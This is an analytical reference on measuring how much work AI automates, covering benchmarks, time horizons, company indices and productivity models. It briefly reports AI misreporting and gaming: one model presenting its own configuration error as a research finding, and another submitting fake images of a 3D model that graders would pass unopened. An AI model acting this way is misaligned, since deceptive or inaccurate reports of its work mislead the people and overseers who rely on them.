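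The missing 35% may also be the hard part. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher might need longer to find such a mistake than to rerun the pilot.

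Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making a basic chart, which it can usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch AI therefore removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do is sensible when testing what it still can't do, but it biases the share of tasks automated downwards. If AI can do only one task on a list of about a dozen, removing that task lowers the share from about 8% to zero. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard in a later run either, which included those two newer models.

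### Work that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass, so it is much closer than a rubric average to an automation share.

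When the index came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the gain came from a better setup, in which a second AI agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

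US export controls cut the Fable 5 run short after 218 of 240 projects. The model scored 16%, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. Chance adds more uncertainty than the missing projects do, because even if the 218 are a random sample of freelance work, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. A score of 16% is therefore too close to 20% to show whether the true share is above it.

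| Test | What it samples | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Text tasks from O*NET | A worker grades the answer usable without edits | Above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (best models, 2025-Q3) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Work at one research group | Every rubric item met | 65% of items, no whole tasks (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | A paying client would accept it | 16.1% of projects (July 2026) |

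The rows have different dates, which makes the contrast sharper because the oldest models have the highest score. The rows differ mostly in the work tested and the standard applied. A short written answer to a complete brief is far easier to get right than a finished animation with all its files.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval instead compares AI's work with work by people in 44 US occupations. This doesn't measure whether a client would accept the AI's output. It can be better than a weak piece of human work and still be unusable, or worse than an excellent piece and still be good enough. A GDPval score of 50% would therefore not mean that AI could take over half of the tasks.

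Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They would rather test the fields where the best models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate. This approach makes sense for comparing top models, but it is unsuitable for measuring the share of tasks AI could automate, because a sample that leaves out ordinary work can't show how much of that work AI could do.

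### From a time horizon to a share

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress, and people often treat it as if it measured the share of tasks automated. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a curve of success rate against the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the task length, in professionals' time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

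METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that AI models' time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

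A 27-hour horizon does not say what share of work AI can do, because it does not say how much work consists of 27-hour tasks. To convert it, someone needs the distribution of task lengths:

$$S = \sum_j h_j\,p(T_j), \qquad p(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b\,\log_{10}(T/H)}}$$

H is the horizon, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the fraction of working hours that goes into tasks of length T. Take a horizon of 10 hours, a steepness of 1.08 as in METR's data, and two hypothetical workplaces:

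| Task length | AI success | Hours at a help desk | Hours at an engineering firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 hours | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| **Average success, by hours** | | **76%** | **43%** |
| **Hours in tasks with at least 80% success** | | **50%** | **5%** |

The same model with the same horizon could count as automating from 5% to 76% of the work. If the horizon grows tenfold, which takes a year at the current pace, average success rises to 89% at the help desk and 66% at the engineering firm. The share of hours in tasks with at least 80% success rises to 80% at the help desk and 20% at the engineering firm. Even after the tenfold increase, four-fifths of the engineers' hours are in tasks where AI fails too often.

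Nobody has good data on h for the whole economy. In the MIT sample, the median task took 2.75 hours and a tenth took half an hour or less, but the tasks were invented examples of text work and the figures are not weighted by working time. The durations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated for 876 occupations could be a start. Time sheets would need careful interpretation, because METR counts a task as one piece of work that people can't easily split up. By that rule, a day spent answering queries counts as many very short tasks rather than one long task.

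Even with perfect data on task lengths, the conversion would need a separate horizon for each kind of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon hardly makes sense for work where success does not depend on length, as seems roughly true of the legal tasks in the MIT study, because there is no particular length at which success drops to 50%. 新智元 reported that longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were not reliably harder either.

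In the MIT data, success on the pooled curve falls to 50% at a task length of about 100 hours. METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Both numbers can be right, because the MIT figure is for written answers to complete briefs and METR's is for working software.

The Remote Labor Index provides a check on whether software time horizons carry over to freelance work. If horizons grew at METR's estimated pace, a 27-hour horizon in November would have been about 12 hours in July, close to the length of the median freelance project. If those horizons applied to freelance work, the best model should have completed about half of the projects, but it completed 16%.

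The horizons are also uncertain. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as a known number, although it is often based on a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more certain than any particular horizon, and the low and high readings of a threshold such as "a horizon of 40 hours" could differ by two doublings or more.

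### How these tests fail

A test saturates when models pass nearly everything in it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

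Saturation is a bigger problem for a horizon than for a share. If a sample represents real work fairly and AI passes 98% of it, testers have learned what they wanted to know. But if they replace the tasks that AI can do with harder ones, the score falls or stays level while AI improves, and it no longer describes a fixed list of tasks. Keeping the old tasks and reporting them separately would avoid this.

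A more serious failure is to treat results on clean tasks as representative of messy ones. Testers like tasks that a computer can grade, and automatic grading also lets AI companies train models on them. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In its November update, METR added work that calls for judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

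*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's records of its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. The direction of the gap is convincing, but its size is less so, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks that staff hand to AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80% at any task length.

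Grading with AI is cheaper than using people, but it introduces errors. The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could replace the human graders of the Remote Labor Index. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect this only by opening the model. An AI grader that didn't open it would pass the work. Such errors could raise the measured share of automated projects from 6% to nearly 20% without any change in what AI can do.

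Very different patterns of success across tasks can produce the same 50% success rate. METR runs each task six times. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could consider giving GPT-5 the tasks in the first group, so the usable share of that work was nearer 33% than 50%.

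Six successes out of six are weak evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeds only 61% of the time would do this one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that AI succeeds at least 95% of the time on a task, a tester needs 59 successes in a row. Doing that for every task in O*NET would take more than a million graded attempts, so a capability share that requires high reliability will for now depend on testing a few important tasks thoroughly.

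## Scoring real work from records

Companies already keep records of who did what, such as code changes, chat messages and the logs of AI agents. Anyone with access to them can estimate a deployed share without paying for a single test. The method is to write a list of tasks, match a sample of real work to it, grade each task by how much of it AI did, and add up the results:

$$S_L = \sum_{i:\;g_i \ge L} w_i$$

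Here g is the grade of task i, w is its weight, and L is the lowest grade that counts as automated. The formula has the same form as the one for a capability share, but uses a grade for AI's part in the work instead of AI's success rate.

An alternative to scoring records is to survey staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its employees used a model, but METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Records don't depend on anyone's memory, but someone still has to grade them.

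### A task list for AI research

Epoch AI's finer list, drafted in June 2026, has over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. The "run" category covers monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware, and keeping the service stable for users.

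Epoch AI drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. Epoch AI decided against sorting tasks by stage of model development because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared on the list several times.

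Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a hypothetical researcher who looks after a training run.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, shortened | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | Reads the logs alone |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Asks a chatbot what an error message means |
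| 2: Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | Has AI summarize the logs every morning |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | Has AI look for the cause of a fault, chooses a fix, and has AI write it |
| 4: Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asks AI to keep the run healthy and approves its fixes |
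| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Reads about the faults afterwards, if at all |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on company policy. If a company requires a person to approve every fix, this task can't reach level 5, however good the AI is.

Epoch AI rated current AI systems on its tasks by judgement, and calls the ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that the list may omit tasks and that AI may make some of the listed tasks unnecessary. For example, AI systems that communicate in other ways might never need to write a memo of key takeaways. If future AI does research very differently from humans, the list could omit most of what matters. So a low share of automated tasks on this list would be weak evidence that AI research still depends on people, unless someone has checked that the research still consists of these tasks.

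### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic applied the levels to its own work three months later. It published the results on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Besides its R&D Automation Index, the company measured how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

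The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages, and other documents. It grouped them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

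| What counts as automated | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Level 5 (autonomous) | 0% |
| Level 4 or above (AI leads) | 26% |
| Level 3 or above (AI collaborates) | More than 90% |

Someone who had promised to act when the share of automated tasks reached 20% could say that it was still at zero, had recently passed 20%, or had passed it long ago. Between 64% and 74% of the work was at level 3, so most of the difference depends on whether close collaboration counts as automation.

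Averaging the grades would not settle this, because reporting the average of about 3 out of 5 as "60% automated" assumes that the step from level 0 to level 1 is as big as the step from level 4 to level 5. A chatbot that explains an error message changes much less than an AI system that nobody supervises.

Level 4 is probably the most useful of the three for tracking change. The share at level 3 or above has little room to rise, and the share at level 5 could stay at zero as long as Anthropic wants a person to approve the work.

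None of these figures measures how good Claude is at research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) makes this point about a forecast that AI would surpass human AI researchers within nine months, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had heard from an unnamed contact at Anthropic. The index can't confirm or refute that forecast because it records how people and Claude divided the work.

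Work that leaves few records is also hard to sample. An agent logs every step, but two researchers who decide over lunch to abandon a project may write nothing down. If a fifth of Anthropic's research work left no record and AI led none of it, AI's share of all the work would be about 21%, rather than the 26% measured from recorded work.

As with O*NET, the result depends on how the categories are weighted. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, a 26% share would mean that AI leads about 98 of them, but those 98 could fill much more or much less than 26% of the working week.

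### From under 1% to 26% in six months

The share of work that AI led rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26%. A fairly gradual change in how Anthropic works could have produced this jump, even though it looks sudden.

Suppose AI's part in each task is a score that can fall between the whole levels, and the grader rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of half a level. The share of tasks at level L or above is then

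$$S_L = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-0.5-\mu}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An average of 3.18 comes close to all three of the August results, and an average of 2.34 puts 1% of tasks at level 4 or above, as in February.

| | Average score | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (illustration) | 2.34 | 37% | 1% | 0% |
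| August (illustration) | 3.18 | 91% | 26% | 0.4% |

The average rises by less than one level, yet the share at level 4 or above grows 26-fold, because many tasks were just below level 4. The 37% comes from assuming a bell curve, not from Anthropic's records. But on any scale with a cut-off, a small rise in the average can produce a large rise in the share above it, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the 26%.

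The share in the illustration also depends heavily on how strict the grader is. A grader a quarter of a level stricter would lower August's share at level 4 or above from 26% to 13%, and one a quarter of a level more lenient would raise it to 44%. The margin of error from sampling is much smaller, about 0.7 percentage points for a random sample of 15,000 tasks.

Having Claude grade its own part in the work is therefore a bigger concern than the sample size. On the Remote Labor Index, AI graders overstated one model's score almost threefold. Those graders were judging the quality of finished projects, which may be harder than judging who did what, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's grader is too lenient. People could check this fairly cheaply by regrading a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If the two sets of grades typically differ by about one level per task, 400 tasks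 would be enough to estimate the average difference to within a tenth of a level.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that the evaluators can monitor measures like this one. METR has already assessed AI R&D at the company, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI companies don't yet have a common method for this measurement, so 26% at another company could mean something quite different.

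### Tasks that people chose to delegate

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also used Epoch AI's list, but to sort the output of the company's coding agents, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were doing more of every kind of work, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

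This fits the idea that people still set the direction, but tokens are a poor measure of who does. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the tests for a small program can take thousands of words. Planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if AI did all the planning.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these figures:

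| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

A task that an agent doesn't complete unaided may still succeed with help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% unaided completion rate as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher. Such tasks are common. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, so the overall success rate for tasks of that length was more than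 double the unaided rate.

The 46% is a share of the tasks researchers delegated, not of all their research tasks of that length. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks unaided, and if they delegated a tenth, less than 5%.

People also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI warned of this when it published the comparison. To see how much it could matter, suppose there are only easy and hard tasks:

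| | Easy tasks among those delegated | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 22% | 70% | 10% | 23% |
| October, if people learned to delegate easier tasks | 60% | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| October, if AI improved and people delegated harder tasks | 12% | 90% | 40% | 46% |

The middle and bottom rows have the same overall success rate. In the middle row, the AI is no better than in March, and researchers have only learned which tasks not to give it. In the bottom row, the AI has improved so much that they trust it with harder work, which hides part of the gain.

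OpenAI's evidence points more towards the bottom row. Its September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Comparing only tasks of similar length removes some of that effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving current agents a random sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March.

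The success rates also depend on grading by AI. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. Suppose the classifier finds 40 successes and 40 failures in 100 tasks and can't decide about the other 20. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases may well include more failures than successes, since a researcher who gives up on an agent and does the work by hand may leave no clear ending in the log.

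OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question is closer to Cotra's about removing people or AI than to measuring the share of tasks automated. The choice was hypothetical, though.

### Lines of code and hours of runtime

The most widely quoted figures measure AI's share of code. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared software in May 2026. Three months later, AI led only 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. Both figures can be right, because a share of code overstates the share of work in several ways.

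AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for more of it. A team that writes 1,000 lines a week might start using AI to produce another 4,000 lines of tests, charts and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI would then write 80% of the team's code without having taken over any of the work the team was already doing.

In practice, the amount of code AI writes seems to be a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the additional code has little value. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic was shipping eight times as much code, but that the gain in productivity was unclear.

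Writing code is also only part of the job. An engineer might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI takes over 80% of that coding, it saves 9.6 hours, or 24% of the week. If checking the AI's code then takes four extra hours, the net saving is 5.6 hours, or 14%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

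A line of code that AI typed may depend on a person's decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Counting lines credits all of that work to Claude, including the part that depended on the person's expertise.

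Hours of runtime mislead in a similar way, because a researcher can set four agents to work on the same bug and use only one of the results, but the hours of all four would count as work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent's hour counted the same as a person's, AI would have been doing 76% of the work, and would have passed 50% in about June, when total agent runtime overtook human labour.

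*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures. This would catch some of what code counts miss. If AI really takes over coding, people should spend fewer hours on it, and the records should show where those hours went. For the team with 4,000 additional lines in the example, coding hours would barely change.

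A reader objected on Redwood Research's blog that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company does. Measuring time carefully would not answer this objection. It also applies to Anthropic's index, which sampled tasks in July 2026, when cheap AI labour had already made some new projects worthwhile. If many of the tasks that AI leads are ones nobody would have paid a person to do, the 26% overstates how much of the earlier work AI has taken over. Applying the grades to a list of tasks from before 2025 would help to show by how much.

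### What chatbot records measure

Nobody has internal records for the whole economy, so researchers often turn to records of chatbot use. The best-known source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic explains that the index covers conversations in the Claude app, mostly with consumers, and traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

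For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts. The questions covered how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, education or personal use. Claude also estimated how long the task would take a person without AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

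The index separates "automation" from "augmentation". Asking Claude to translate a text into French counts as automation, while writing a report together with it counts as augmentation. In the January edition, augmentation was slightly more common.

The percentage describes only conversations with Claude. The records leave out work that people do without it, so the percentage doesn't mean AI has automated half of anyone's work. If a company with a thousand employees used Claude only once in a year, to translate one letter, its automation share by this measure would be 100%.

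A conversation also counts once whether it replaces five minutes of work or a whole day. Suppose an accounting office does 1,000 hours of work a month and has 100 conversations with a chatbot:

| Use | Conversations | Work replaced per conversation | Total work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating emails | 60 | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Building spreadsheets | 40 | 1 hour | 40 hours |

Translation makes up 60% of the conversations, 11% of the work that the chatbot replaced, and 0.5% of all the office's work. The chatbot's deployed share is 4.5% by hours. The conversations alone aren't enough to calculate that share, because the 1,000 hours appear only in the office's records.

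The figures also depend on which conversations are sampled. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through the API were automation, compared with about 50% in the Claude app. If the API's share of a combined sample grew from a fifth to half, the overall automation share would rise from 55% to 64% even if neither group changed how it used Claude. A newspaper could easily report that rise as businesses and consumers handing over more of their work.

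The January records included more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations, according to Anthropic. The recorded tasks are about a sixth of O*NET's list, but a task can enter the records when very few people use Claude for it, so this doesn't mean a sixth of the tasks are automated.

Chatbot records are still good evidence of which tasks people bring to AI and how they divide the work with it. But Poleg, who charts the automation percentages in *AI at Work*, warns against generalizing from the Claude sample to all workers, employers or AI systems.

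The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's report says the company had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions. To help fill this gap, Anthropic now also surveys users about how AI is changing their work. Surveying only Claude's users would still leave out people who don't use it. To estimate a deployed share for a whole occupation, someone would have to ask a random sample of its workers, including those who never use AI, how they spent their hours.

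## What a given share does to the speed of work

When AI leads 26% of a company's research, the speedup can differ from 26% because it depends on how much faster AI makes those tasks and how long people still need for everything else. For the same reason, raising the share from 80% to 90% can speed up the work far more than raising it from 20% to 30%.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours. AI then makes a fraction f of that time go m times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 100(1 − f) + 100f/m hours. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the total speed-up:

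$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+\frac{f}{m}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. As m grows, f/m shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Working time that AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up if AI makes it 10 times faster | Limit if it takes no time at all |
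|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 20% to 30% lifts the limit on the overall speedup from 1.25 times to 1.43 times, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the limit from 5 times to 10 times. Faster AI barely helps when the share is 26%, because people's own work takes up nearly all the remaining time, but the AI's speed matters a great deal at 99%.

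This makes the top of the S-shaped curve from the beginning of this reference more important than it looks. If s is the share on that curve, the limit on speed is 1/(1 − s) = 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)), which keeps growing exponentially while the share levels off. In the fast world, the share takes 1.6 years to go from 90% to 99%, and the limit on speed rises tenfold in that time.

The last tasks may take much longer than that. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from the data the work produces. If the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power of time. If it shrank in proportion to 1/t, for example, and stood at 10% after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%. People keep those tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines, even where machines could do them.

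Amdahl's law rests on strict assumptions. The fraction f has to be a share of the hours the work took before AI, not of the number of tasks. The new time has to include any time people spend checking AI's work. Most importantly, the mix of work has to stay fixed, so every project needs the same amount of each task as before and nobody shifts effort towards the tasks AI has sped up.

Anthropic has called its code-review bottleneck a textbook example of the law, according to The Next Web. But when code takes little effort to produce, a company can also change what work it does.

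### When people can change the mix

One kind of work can sometimes make up for another. For example, a research team might run twenty cheap experiments where it used to spend a week debating which two to run. Economists measure how easily this can be done with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Two kinds of work are complements, like engines and wheels, if σ is below 1, and substitutes, like trains and buses, if it is above 1.

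The formulas below give the uplift U, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. As before, f is the fraction of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and m is how many times faster AI makes those tasks.

With fixed proportions (σ = 0), the uplift follows Amdahl's law. Once a factory has enough wheels for its engines, more wheels are useless, so the slowest task sets the pace:

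$$U = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/m}$$

At σ = 1, the relationship is called Cobb-Douglas, after the economists who popularized it. More of one task always helps, but by less and less. Each doubling of AI's speed multiplies the uplift by 2^f, so slow tasks hold the work back without ever capping it:

$$U = m^f$$

The general case is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

$$U = \left[f\,m^{\sigma-1}+(1-f)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

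When σ is below 1, the exponent σ − 1 is negative, so the term with m in it shrinks towards zero as AI gets faster. Only (1 − f), the slow work, then affects the result. When σ is above 1, the term with m grows until the slow work hardly matters. Here are the results when AI speeds up half of the original working time:

| Elasticity (σ) | Uplift if AI is 10 times faster | Uplift if AI is 1,000 times faster |
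|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 500 |

Automating 50% of tasks could therefore double the speed of work or increase it far more, depending on a number that nobody has measured well for research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found a way to narrow it down, although some colleagues disagree with the conclusions. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If the company's researchers used to spend half their time coding, and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because extra code would have been useless without more of the other work. So if the new code is as valuable as the old, Amdahl's law is too pessimistic for these researchers.

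Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Given the eightfold rise in code, changing σ makes little difference, and the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are strong complements, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce that much code, which freed a lot of time for the other work. If they are substitutes, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

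The assumed share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job and speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Kwa settled on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which seems reasonable for mid-2026.

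### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to US total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The estimate multiplies the share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI by the fraction of those that firms could profitably automate, the average saving, and labour's share of costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both:

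| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. The 20% also explains less of Acemoglu's low result than people might expect, because only 23% of that 20% counts as automated, or 4.6% of GDP, and AI saves only about a quarter of the labour cost on that part.

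The Stone Center's page still listed Acemoglu's original inputs in November 2026, beside a newer set. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for 2030. The productivity gain over six years is 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the modest scenario, at the low end of this range.

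In Acemoglu's formula, each extra percentage point of automation adds the same amount to the estimated gain. The formula is a good approximation when the share and the savings are small. But suppose AI cut costs by 90% on 90% of all work. Total costs would fall by 81%, and the same budget would buy 5.3 times as much. Treating the 81% as the gain in output would miss most of the increase, so the formula is a poor guide to thresholds near full automation.

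Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, presented the company's estimate of AI's boost to US productivity growth at Harvard in September 2026. Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist, replied that the parts of the economy AI can't yet automate may limit the total boost (赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). His objection follows the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, applied to a national economy.

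### Cotra's calculation

One can also work backwards from how fast AI is improving to how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra (2026) did this in November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after METR estimated that the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that estimate.

Capabilities improve because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally account for a fraction a of progress, and computing power for training keeps growing at its old pace. For progress to double, algorithms must improve x times faster than before:

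$$a\,x+(1-a)=2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{1+a}{a}$$

x is 2.5 if a is two-thirds and 3 if a is one-half. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship in which the two matter equally:

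$$x = L^{0.5}\,C^{0.5}$$

If AI speeds up labour while C stays on its old path, L has to rise by a factor of x². An x of 2 to 3 therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times faster.

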